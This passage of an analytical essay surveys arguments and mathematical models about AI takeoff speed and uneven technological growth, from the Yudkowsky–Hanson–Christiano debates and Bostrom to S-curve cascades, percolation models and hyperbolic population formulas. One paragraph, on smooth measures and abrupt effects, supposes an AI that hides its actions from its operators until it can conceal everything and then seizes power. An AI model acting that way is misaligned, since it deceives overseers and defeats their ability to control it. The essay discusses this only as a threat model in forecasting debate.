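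Yudkowsky expected an uneven path, in which improvements might come easily for a long stretch and then become hard, or the reverse. An insight such as calculus makes a whole range of problems easier at once. In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post, he added the "overhang", a stock of resources that an AI can suddenly start to use. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computing power. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five, and each later improvement runs on far more hardware. His hard takeoff is therefore a kind of uneven growth in which one spurt goes so far that later slowdowns don't matter.

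He also thought a soft takeoff would be a coincidence. Once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, he expected the process to peter out or run away, since only diminishing returns of exactly the right strength would keep it between the two. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's own equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, allows any speed, depending on m. Another observed that people would do all the early work and that the AI would rely on the human economy for parts, which ties the process to human timescales. These are good objections. Even if growth follows dy/dt = y^r, with r = 1.05 and a starting rate of 100% a year, the growth rate takes ten years to double, so a soft takeoff is possible under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky supposed.

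Hanson looked for a real group that had tried to take off by improving its own tools, and chose the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in the most powerful technology of the century, but it never became radically productive. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right, and said nobody expects a theory of cities that would make one new city vastly better than all the others.

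Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. He also said he expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth by two to six factors of ten before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, not the twenty factors of ten in about a week that Hanson had attributed to him. They still disagreed about how much of intelligence comes from a few deep insights into its architecture and how much from accumulated knowledge and detail.

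### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for deep insights is human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of a typical primate of the same size, and he puts the DNA that humans and chimpanzees share at 95%, yet humans build spacecraft. Natural selection had worked on brains with roughly constant force for hundreds of millions of years, and the gains of the last few million years were no smaller than earlier ones. He infers that the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns by the time humans evolved. He also suggests, only tentatively, that general intelligence may resemble a machine that becomes far more powerful when its last gear is fitted. He is tentative because the human and chimpanzee lines have been separate long enough for many adaptations to build up.

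Hanson attributes the same facts to culture. Language and free hands let humans pass on what they had learned, and culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it to build on. On this account, humans did cross a threshold, but in their ability to share knowledge rather than in the design of their brains. An AI that learns from human writing would already be past that threshold.

Christiano replies that evolution was not optimizing for technological ability. Chimpanzees gain little from small improvements in abstract thought, so large gains in technological ability could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and will make such gains as soon as they can. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but, through a strange oversight, has no sales department.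 Its sales jump overnight when it finally sets one up, but only because it had neglected to do so earlier.

Yudkowsky answers that a few genetic changes gave humans many new abilities at once, so small design changes with very broad effects must exist, regardless of who is searching for them. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether AI developers would find such a change all at once or approach it through weaker versions that were already worth selling. Alexander ended up thinking that the chimpanzee example should carry little weight.

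### Smooth measures and abrupt effects

Christiano argues more generally that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that one will already transform the world. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. According to Alexander, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

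In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky grants that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it must have nearly the same effect. For example, the Wright brothers built earlier machines, but none flew 80% as well. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo contained little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had a tenth of its transactions. Yudkowsky argues that a historian can always find a measure on which progress was continuous, but that people may have had no reason to watch that measure at the time.

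His favourite example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. In one pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 new ones, and in another, almost identical pile, to 1.0006. After 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to 0.25% of its original size in the first pile but grows about 400-fold in the second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's first reactor, which was a warm heap of bricks until it passed the threshold of one new neutron per neutron, after which its radioactivity kept rising.

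The physics also partly supports Christiano. If a steady source feeds neutrons into a pile below the threshold, their number settles at 1/(1 − k) times what the source supplies per generation, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. That is 10 times when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Anyone who tracks the neutron count can see the threshold approaching, and Fermi knew that each added layer of bricks raised k. But he knew from theory what to measure, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

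To see how far Yudkowsky's point holds, suppose an AI system's error rate per step halves every year and a task succeeds only if every step is right.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 100-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 20% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 67% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 82% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
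| 6 | 0.05% | 95% | 61% |
| 7 | 0.025% | 98% | 78% |

A smooth measure can hide an abrupt effect. The error rate falls exponentially throughout, but the success rate on the long task stays near zero for three years, then rises from 2% to 61% in the next three. If users wait until the odds of success are better than even, the change is sharper still, because they never use the system for the long task until some day in the sixth year and use it every time after that.

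But by the time the long task succeeds 2% of the time, the short one succeeds two times out of three. In an economy with tasks of many lengths, total usefulness would grow fairly steadily, as Christiano expects. The threshold also takes time to cross. For any long task, raising the success rate from 2% to 61% takes three halvings of the error rate. For this to happen within days, the error rate would have to halve about once a day, and the existence of a threshold doesn't make it fall that fast.

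Yudkowsky's position is strongest where one task matters more than all the others together. His example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. It has reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, and to act once it can hide everything. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its abilities grew smoothly. He also expects regulation to limit the effects of weaker systems. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when most of the delay is bureaucratic. These points make a sudden seizure of power more plausible than a sudden jump in economic growth.

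### Chalmers and Bostrom on the step to superintelligence

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to derive Good's intelligence explosion from general premises. His argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. The same arithmetic applies to any technology, as long as the generations follow one another quickly.

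Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He thinks Turing's design abilities were only a little greater than the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while others designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers.

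The word "always" matters a great deal here. Suppose the first generation improves intelligence by 10%, and each later generation's percentage gain is 90% of the previous one. Intelligence then stays below 2.7 times its starting level, however many generations follow.

Bostrom's version, in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), allows for changing difficulty. He writes the rate of change in intelligence as a ratio:

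rate of change = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

A single discovery could cause a jump by sharply reducing the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. He suggests that one clever software insight might be all that is missing, in which case a lone programmer could set off an intelligence explosion. He adds that developers could make quick gains by improving the first emulation of a human brain, or by giving a system far more to read or better hardware.

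Thorstad agrees that the last three would improve AI but sees no reason to think they would make it superintelligent. He regards the single insight as a mere possibility for which Bostrom has given no evidence. The essayist Brian Tomasik has criticised the same chapter, drawing on experience with software.

Bostrom also gives a numerical example in which constant human effort has been doubling a system's capability every 18 months, which implies that recalcitrance fell as capability rose. The system then starts adding its own effort, which equals the human effort at first and grows in proportion to the system's capability. From that point, capability doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

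Bostrom based the 18-month doubling roughly on Moore's law and software advances, and here Thorstad's criticism is decisive. Effort was far from constant, since the research needed for each doubling of chip density rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Capability has also grown more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers' intelligence grew as much. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

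This finding is evidence against a takeoff driven by hardware, but much weaker evidence against one driven by a discovery. Part of the linearity comes from the choice of scale, as with Elo ratings in chess, and part depends on the method used. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky discusses the observation that chess programs need exponentially more search for each equal gain in rating, while human players seem to need only linearly more study. He attributes the difference to human players' grasp of the regularities of the game. Returns to computing power under the old methods are therefore a poor guide to returns under a much better one.

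*Summary* (Harris, 2024) condensed Thorstad's paper for an online forum, where the AI forecaster Jaime Sevilla objected that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most work and its output can pay for more AI. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. He said they were one of five reasons for doubt, and that defenders of the hypothesis had not produced an argument strong enough to outweigh them. Another reader asked what evidence, short of an actual takeoff, would satisfy him. It is fair to require a strong argument before believing in a singularity, but the lack of one does not make a sudden jump unlikely enough to ignore.

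### An undiscovered core of intelligence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most direct case that a single discovery could cause a sudden jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and nobody has yet found. He points to the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain fits into a rather small genome. With that same design, humans invented farming, science and computers, though evolution had not prepared them for any of these. Byrnes expects an AI with the same core to learn new jobs by itself, as people do, with no development work for each one.

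He guesses that once such an AI does anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of takeoff through automated research. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and perhaps only a single training run. AI that improves itself would only shorten this period. Training might need no more than one gaming graphics card. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that takeoff would be sharp even if optimisation power did not increase.

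One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, but he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs that look simple in hindsight took a great deal of work to find.

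Another objection, suggested by Christiano's argument, is that inferior but useful AIs would come first, because developers could use greater speed, more copies and larger scale to make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reached the human level. Byrnes answers that a gradual path would need a bottleneck that let the AI do impressive things but kept it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot see what that could be. Hanson would presumably say that the bottleneck is the mass of knowledge and detail that any capable mind needs. Byrnes thinks that an AI with the core could acquire this itself, and that training it to an adult human level would take a couple of weeks.

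The cortex proves that a very capable learning algorithm exists. It provides much less support for the figure of 30 person-years, because evolution provides no example of engineers improving a working copy. Byrnes presents both that figure and the single graphics card as his own guesses.

### What language models have changed

Large language models are evidence against the original scenario, in which a small team's obscure program suddenly takes over the world. Progress has come through enormous spending on computing power, and weaker models were widely used before stronger ones existed, as Christiano's view predicts. Even in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3 was general in a "weirdly shallow" way, and that this kind of training leads somewhat more toward systems with broad but partial abilities. Byrnes reports that most safety researchers now consider the sudden-takeover scenario extremely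 unlikely or already falsified.

Evidence since the 2008 debate is mixed. In a 2011 post, Hanson predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from vast amounts of mental content and computing power, with architecture a minor addition. Language models fit this prediction well, since they get most of their ability from imitating huge quantities of human text. But Hanson also had hopes for Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand, and he expected emulations of human brains to arrive before other kinds of AI. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc and to insist that a system has to learn. One general training method also works across many fields, which seems to fit his view of intelligence better than the comparison to a city built up detail by detail.

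Byrnes also expects language models to remain research aids, like search engines, and expects people rather than AI to discover the next paradigm. If language models discover it instead, the discovery will be part of the gradual automation of research, but the jump that follows could be just as sharp.

The success of language models does not settle whether a much better method exists. It may even have increased the effect that discovering one would have, because the data centres that companies built for these models are an overhang in Yudkowsky's sense. A far more efficient algorithm could use that hardware immediately, and Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. The algorithm might also attract little notice beforehand, because any new approach will look unimpressive until it does something that language models cannot, and they can already do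 a great deal.

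## Models of uneven growth: S-curves, cascades and cycles

In the discovery scenario, one new method replaces an exhausted one and starts a takeoff. In most mathematical models of uneven growth, such replacements happen repeatedly, and each new method runs into its own limits. The models differ in what determines the size and timing of the steps, and some allow a singularity.

### The logistic equation

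Their usual building block is the logistic equation. A Brown University page on population models traces it to P. F. Verhulst, who assumed in 1838 that natural checks slow every population as it grows. The equation given earlier can also be written as dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), so growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains. If t₀ is the midpoint, the solution is:

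A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The percentage growth rate falls linearly as A rises, from k at the start to k/2 at the midpoint and zero at the ceiling.

The equation also shows how late the bend becomes visible. An exponential with the same beginning exceeds the S-curve by 11% when the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, by 15% at 13% of the ceiling and by 100% at the midpoint. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) treats a 15% gap as the point where nobody could confuse the two curves, and the quantity still has to grow more than sevenfold after that to reach its ceiling.

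### S-curves inside S-curves

*Fractal aspects of natural growth* (Modis, 1994) breaks one large S-curve into a chain of smaller ones. Each small curve describes growth into a niche that some invention has opened, and the next begins where it ends, so growth alternates between fast and slow periods. Modis worked this out for Digital Equipment Corporation's computer sales and suggested that any growth process would split up in the same way. The small curves could then contain still smaller ones, which is why he calls growth fractal. His other examples include Italy's railways, which spread in three waves, and the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four waves over three centuries.

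The small curves are tall and long near the middle of the large curve and become lower and shorter toward both ends. Modis uses this pattern to estimate how much growth is left. For example, if computer product names change three times as often as they used to, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted.

When new generations of a technology arrive at ever shorter intervals, Kurzweil sees acceleration, whereas Modis sees a technology nearing its limit. Both interpretations fit the shorter intervals, but measuring the gain from each generation can show which is right, because in Modis's scheme the gains shrink along with the intervals.

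His own application to Windows went wrong. In 2012 he noted that XP had lasted longer than any other version and that its successors were lasting about half as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But Microsoft then took more than six years, from 2015 to 2021, to release a successor to Windows 10, longer than XP had lasted.

### A cascade with an exponential envelope

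A cascade of S-curves can follow an exponential for as long as new curves keep coming. Suppose that a new technology starts every ten years and raises performance tenfold. It follows a logistic curve that is steepest after five years and 99% complete after ten, and earlier technologies did the same. One decade then looks like this:

| Year | Performance | Growth over the previous year | Steady exponential |
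|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 23% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 45% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 65% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 61% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 38% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 18% | 5.0 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 8% | 6.3 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 4% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5% | 10.0 |

The next decade repeats the pattern at ten times the level. Anyone who measured performance once a decade would find a perfect exponential, growing 26% a year and doubling every three years. Within each decade, annual growth varies between 4% and 65%.

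A forecaster who extended the growth of year 4 would expect a performance of about 65 in year 10, but the true figure is 10. One who extended the growth of year 9 would expect performance to rise by half over the following decade, but it rises tenfold. According to Physics World, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil thinks people often make the first mistake, taking an early burst of improvement for the start of an exponential, although most new technologies advance in steps with long plateaus between them.

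The S-curves do not determine the shape of the envelope. That depends on how often new ones arrive and how much each one adds:

- If each technology arrives and matures 20% faster than the last, the waits of 10, 8, 6.4 years and so on add up to 50 years, at which point performance becomes infinite.
- If each takes 20% longer than the last, growth slows down forever but never stops.
- If they arrive on schedule but each gain, counted in factors of ten, is 20% smaller than the last, performance levels off at 100,000 times its starting level.

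So a cascade is compatible with a singularity, a plateau or anything in between. This cascade is also uneven but not fractal, because all its unevenness occurs on a single time scale of ten years.

### Modis's case against the singularity

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he expects new ones to replace them indefinitely. Modis replies that these curves are part of a larger S-curve, which will also saturate. He estimates how much growth is left from the point at which growth begins to affect society seriously. In his three examples (US oil production, transistors on a chip and world population), this happened at 7% to 13% of the eventual ceiling. At most a fourteenfold increase would then remain, too little for a singularity.

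He also argues that societies restrain runaway trends without anyone planning it. For about sixty years from the 1920s, American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year, even as the number of cars grew.

The ceilings are the weakest part of this case. Modis fitted the transistor curve to an assumption that growth would end by the late 2020s, rather than finding a ceiling in the data. He expected less than an eightfold increase from 2012, when Intel's Poulson chip had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M2 Ultra of 2023, which joins two chips in one package, has 134 billion. He also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%. Modis had himself warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that fitted curves tend to level off too early and too low.

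The mathematics also doesn't determine which curve is the largest. Modis fits an S-curve to world population data since 1900 and finds that it is well past its midpoint. When he uses data since the time of Christ, he gets a curve that ends at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, give or take 75%. He does not dismiss the second figure, because further S-curves could follow the present one. But if growth is fractal in this way, Kurzweil can argue that the same is true of technology.

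Modis's best-known argument uses milestones such as the invention of writing, the printing press and the internet. He defines the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all major milestones are equally important, so the change that each one brings is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. When he fitted curves to 28 milestones since the Big Bang, a bell-shaped curve and an exponential described them about equally well, but their forecasts differed:

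| Next milestones | Bell-shaped curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reports that none of the five milestones in the right-hand column had occurred. This failure counts against one early singularity date, but not against exponential growth as most people understand it. His exponential runs over milestone numbers instead of years. Each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time and infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2022. In calendar time, that is hyperbolic growth.

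The bell-shaped curve has done only somewhat better. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, and acknowledges that it came ten years earlier than he had forecast. He refitted the curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and now forecasts the next milestone for 2050 to 2052 and the one after for 2085 to 2092.

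The slowdown in this forecast has not begun. Modis dates modern physics and electricity to about 1900, nuclear energy and the transistor to 1950, the internet to 1995 and AI to 2023. The gaps are still shrinking, from 50 years to 45 to 28. On the curve, the next gap is about as long as the last one, and the gaps grow after that. If the next milestone came in 2040, the peak would have to move again.

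The list of milestones also depends on judgement. Modis drew on sources such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, as well as ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions he checked and edited. He concedes that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could by itself make history seem to accelerate, but he doubts the effect is large for the most important milestones.

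Modis also draws on physics to explain why he expects the complexity of the human world to rise and then fall. When cream mixes into coffee, the cup is simple at first, complex while the cream swirls and simple again once it has blended. But this argument applies to a closed system, and human society runs on energy from outside.

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies the cascade idea to AI alone. It fits a sum of several logistic waves to yearly counts of notable AI systems and checks the result against counts of research papers. It finds that the current wave was rising fastest around 2024 and will fade around 2035 to 2040 without a fundamental innovation, and it concludes that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The equation guarantees that conclusion, since a sum of finitely many S-curves always has a ceiling. The counts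 also measure activity in the field, which can change quite differently from what AI can do.

### When S-curves multiply

The condition "unless a fundamental innovation comes" takes an exact form in a theorem by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They treat capability as a product of component technologies, because a better version of one makes the others more valuable. Each component follows an S-curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and k of them pass their inflection points at regular intervals of α, which must be at least 2:

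f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. A logistic curve of this kind grows at a rate of 1 minus the fraction of its ceiling already reached, so its growth rate falls from 1 to 0 around the inflection point. The product's growth rate is therefore roughly the number of factors that have not yet passed their inflection points.

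This gives the theorem's bounds for three periods. Up to time 0, before any component has reached its inflection point, f grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last inflections, f still grows, but the rate drops by one step each time a component passes its inflection point. After the last inflection, f is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow at most fourfold from there.

For example, suppose five components each start out growing at 20% a year, compounded continuously, and their inflection points are twenty years apart. Total growth starts at 100% a year, then falls to about 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and finally zero. The doubling time lengthens from 8 months to 10, 14 and 21 months, and then to three and a half years. A few years of data from any of these stretches would look like a steady exponential.

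In this version all the components are growing from the outset, so growth can only slow down. Ge and colleagues fitted a different model to AI data and used it to argue that a plateau may be near. In their model, a later component can leave capability almost unchanged until it takes off, so growth can also speed up. If each component adds 20 percentage points to annual growth for ten years and a new one arrives every two years, five are active at any time and total growth stays near 100% a year. If a new one arrives only every four years, growth falls to about 50%.

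Lasting exponential growth therefore requires a steady supply of new components, and super-exponential growth requires an increasing supply. The models of self-improvement also depend on whether AI can find new components faster than they become harder to find. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely another large breakthrough is, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the assumption that components multiply.

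### Why steps come in all sizes

These models take the size and timing of new technologies as given. The economists Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen derive both from how people search. They start from the observations that innovations cluster more than random events would and that a few matter far more than the rest.

*A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology Spaces* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2005) represents possible technologies as cells on a grid, some of them randomly set as unworkable. Firms search at random near the best technology in current use, and a discovery becomes usable only when an unbroken path of discovered cells connects it to existing practice. Firms can find a group of advanced designs that nobody can use yet. When someone finds the missing cell between that group and current practice, the frontier of usable technology jumps to the most advanced design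 in the group, even though the last discovery was no bigger than any other.

The outcome depends on the share of workable cells. In percolation, the physics of how liquids seep through porous material, an endless connected region forms only above a critical share. Below that share, workable cells form isolated clusters, and a search eventually gets stuck. Silverberg and Verspagen find that firms that search further afield get stuck less often and innovate faster, up to a plateau. On grids with many workable cells, firms also do worse at a middle range of search distances because they duplicate one another's research.

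The leaps vary greatly in size. In the earlier working paper, *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, their sizes near the critical share resemble a Pareto distribution with infinite variance, so there is no typical size and a few giant leaps account for much of the total progress. With more workable cells, a lognormal distribution fits better. It is also lopsided, but giant leaps are much rarer.

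*Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2005) offers a reason why a real economy might be near the critical share. In its model, each cell has a degree of difficulty, and successful firms get larger research budgets. Innovation sizes are approximately lognormal if firms stay in one region of the grid. If firms instead move to wherever recent progress has been fastest, they crowd together, and the sizes follow a power law over a range of at least a hundredfold. Innovations ten times as large are then about a tenth as common, whatever the model's other settings. Researchers rushing into a promising field could therefore produce very large innovations without any change in the underlying technology.

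If the sizes of jumps follow a power law with infinite variance, the largest jump so far is a poor guide to the largest still to come. In a thousand draws from the distribution just described, the largest is typically about ten times as large as the largest in a hundred. People who call progress fractal usually mean that it will be uneven but manageable, and this result weakens that common argument.

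Uneven growth can also come from the way technology spreads. In *Modelling diffusion of innovations in a social network*, a 2002 model by X. Guardiola and colleagues, one firm at a time makes a random advance. Its neighbours copy it if the gap between them exceeds the cost of switching, and their neighbours may then copy them. When switching is cheap, every advance spreads through the whole network. When it is very expensive, firms advance almost independently. At some costs in between, these cascades of copying come in all sizes, and the sizes follow a power law.

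More long-distance contacts do not always increase progress. *Technological progress and innovation cascades in Watts-Strogatz networks* (Vieira, Gama and Anteneodo, 2026) replaces local links in this model with random distant ones and measures progress as the average total advance in a cascade divided by the average number of firms taking part. At the most favourable switching cost, the distant links reduce progress when each firm has two contacts and increase it when each has six. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the change breaks up local chains of copying, which matters less when there are many such chains. Because they do not measure progress per year, their result is of little use for judging the speed of a takeoff, but it is evidence against the idea that better-connected innovators must always progress faster.

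### How links between parts slow improvement

A single technology can also improve unevenly because of its own design. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a product as a set of components, each with its own cost. Engineers in the model pick a component at random and redesign it, which also changes the cost of every component that depends on it. They keep the new design only if the affected components together cost less than before.

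If each attempt to improve a single component gives it a new cost that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of beating the current cost c is c. A success halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per attempt is c²/2. Successive improvements cut the cost by the same average proportion, but each takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. The average cost after t attempts is exactly 1/(1 + t).

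When each redesign affects d components, several new costs have to turn out well together, which is less likely. Cost then falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The total number of components does not affect this exponent. With γ equal to 1, the formula gives:

| Components affected by each redesign | Cost after doubling the attempts | Increase in attempts for a tenfold cost cut |
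|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 71% | 100 times |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000 times |
| 6 | 89% | 1,000,000 times |

McNerney and colleagues note that real products commonly fall to about 80% of their earlier cost when cumulative production doubles, which matches the third row.

The exponent 1/(γd) is the number of times that cost halves for each doubling of cumulative attempts, which makes it similar to the returns ratio in Forethought's models. For a typical product it is about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1 for accelerating research. The comparison is loose because cumulative production is not the same as research effort, but it suggests that a self-improving system would accelerate more easily if engineers could change its parts independently.

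In real designs, some components are linked to many others and some to only a few. A component can become cheaper when engineers redesign it or another component that affects it, and the easier route determines how fast its cost falls. The slowest component to improve then determines how fast the whole product gets cheaper. In one simulated design, four components were equally slow to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily because their lucky and unlucky periods averaged out. In another, a single component improved much more slowly than the rest and came to dominate the cost, so the total barely moved for long stretches and then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that component succeeded.

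The same kind of bottleneck could therefore cause both long stalls and sudden improvements. However, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that models of this type ignore the exchange between science and technology, through which new knowledge can change what engineers are able to try.

### Oscillations on the way to a singularity

The logistic equation can produce a singularity if its ceiling rises fast enough. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, model a population p that grows toward a ceiling K. They let K rise with p because more people develop more technology, which lets the Earth support more people. If K is proportional to p^δ and δ is greater than 1, the ceiling rises faster than the population. The term that slows growth then becomes negligible, and dp/dt becomes proportional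 to p^(1+δ), which is the hyperbolic case of the standard growth equation.

Johansen and Sornette then add oscillations to the singularity. If t_c is the date of the singularity, their formula contains a term of this form:

(t_c − t)^β × cos(ω ln(t_c − t))

The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, so each cycle is shorter than the last by a constant factor. If that factor is one half and the singularity comes in year 100, a peak in year 20 is followed by peaks in years 60, 80, 90 and 95. The last forty years before the singularity, stretched to twice their length and suitably rescaled in height, have the same pattern as the last eighty.

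A single curve can therefore have both a fractal pattern and a singularity. Growth slows repeatedly along the way, and slow periods that keep getting shorter would be the sign of an approaching singularity.

Johansen and Sornette fitted curves of this family to world population, economic output and stock prices, and estimated a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret that date as a change of regime and think the transition may already have begun, since population growth peaked around 1970.

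The evidence for the oscillations themselves is thin. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that an extra parameter is bound to improve a fit. The cycles also shrink so quickly that the data contain few of them. If each were half as long as the one before, two thousand years of data ending in 2000 would contain only about five.

### How to test for fractal growth

Many mechanisms can produce uneven growth, so the claim that technological progress is fractal is testable only if its supporters specify which statistical pattern they expect and over what range of scales. Based on these models, researchers could measure the sizes of jumps, how jumps cluster and how long fast or slow periods last.

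In a fractal record, jump sizes should follow a power law, with no typical size. A power law is hard to tell from a lognormal distribution, since the two differ mainly in how common the very largest jumps are. Silverberg and Verspagen say that the importance of real innovations appears to follow one or the other. Simulations can generate any number of jumps, but a single technology rarely has more than a few dozen.

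Clustering is easier to measure. If major innovations arrived independently at an average of four per decade, the variance of the count would also be four, and most decades would have between two and six. Clustering would increase the variance, and in a fractal record the excess would grow in a regular way as the counting period lengthened from years to decades.

*Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) studies a related pattern, unbroken runs of new elements in ordered sequences such as texts. The sizes and durations of these runs are expected to follow power laws, but in a large collection of English texts they follow different power laws at different scales.

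Long memory means that fast years tend to follow fast years, even after a long interval. To test for it, an analyst subtracts the long-run trend and measures how far growth strays from it over periods of different lengths. If good and bad years are independent, the typical deviation grows with the square root of time, as in a random walk, so the deviation over sixteen years is four times that over one year. If it grows with the 0.8 power of time, the ratio is about nine. In the ten-year cascade above, the deviation would stop growing after about a decade, which confirms that regular S-curves are not fractal.

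This test needs a long record, since 64 years of annual data contain only four separate sixteen-year periods. The result also depends on which trend the analyst subtracts. A smoothly accelerating curve grows fastest at the end, so subtracting an ordinary exponential from it will make the acceleration look like long memory.

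## What long-run population and economic data show

Estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years, further than any other record relevant to these models. Over that span, both have grown much faster than exponentially, with long setbacks. But neither has kept accelerating since the 1960s, and much of the dispute is about what that slowdown means.

### A formula for doomsday

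In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, which produces an S-curve. Von Foerster's group argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster instead. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted their model to 24 published estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. The growth rate came out almost exactly proportional to the number of people. With t as the year, the formula was:

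N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they called "doomsday", at least partly in jest. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so population should have doubled between 1827 and 1927, again by 1977 and again by 2002. The table compares the formula with estimates that the economist Michael Kremer collected in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and with United Nations figures after 1990.

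| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
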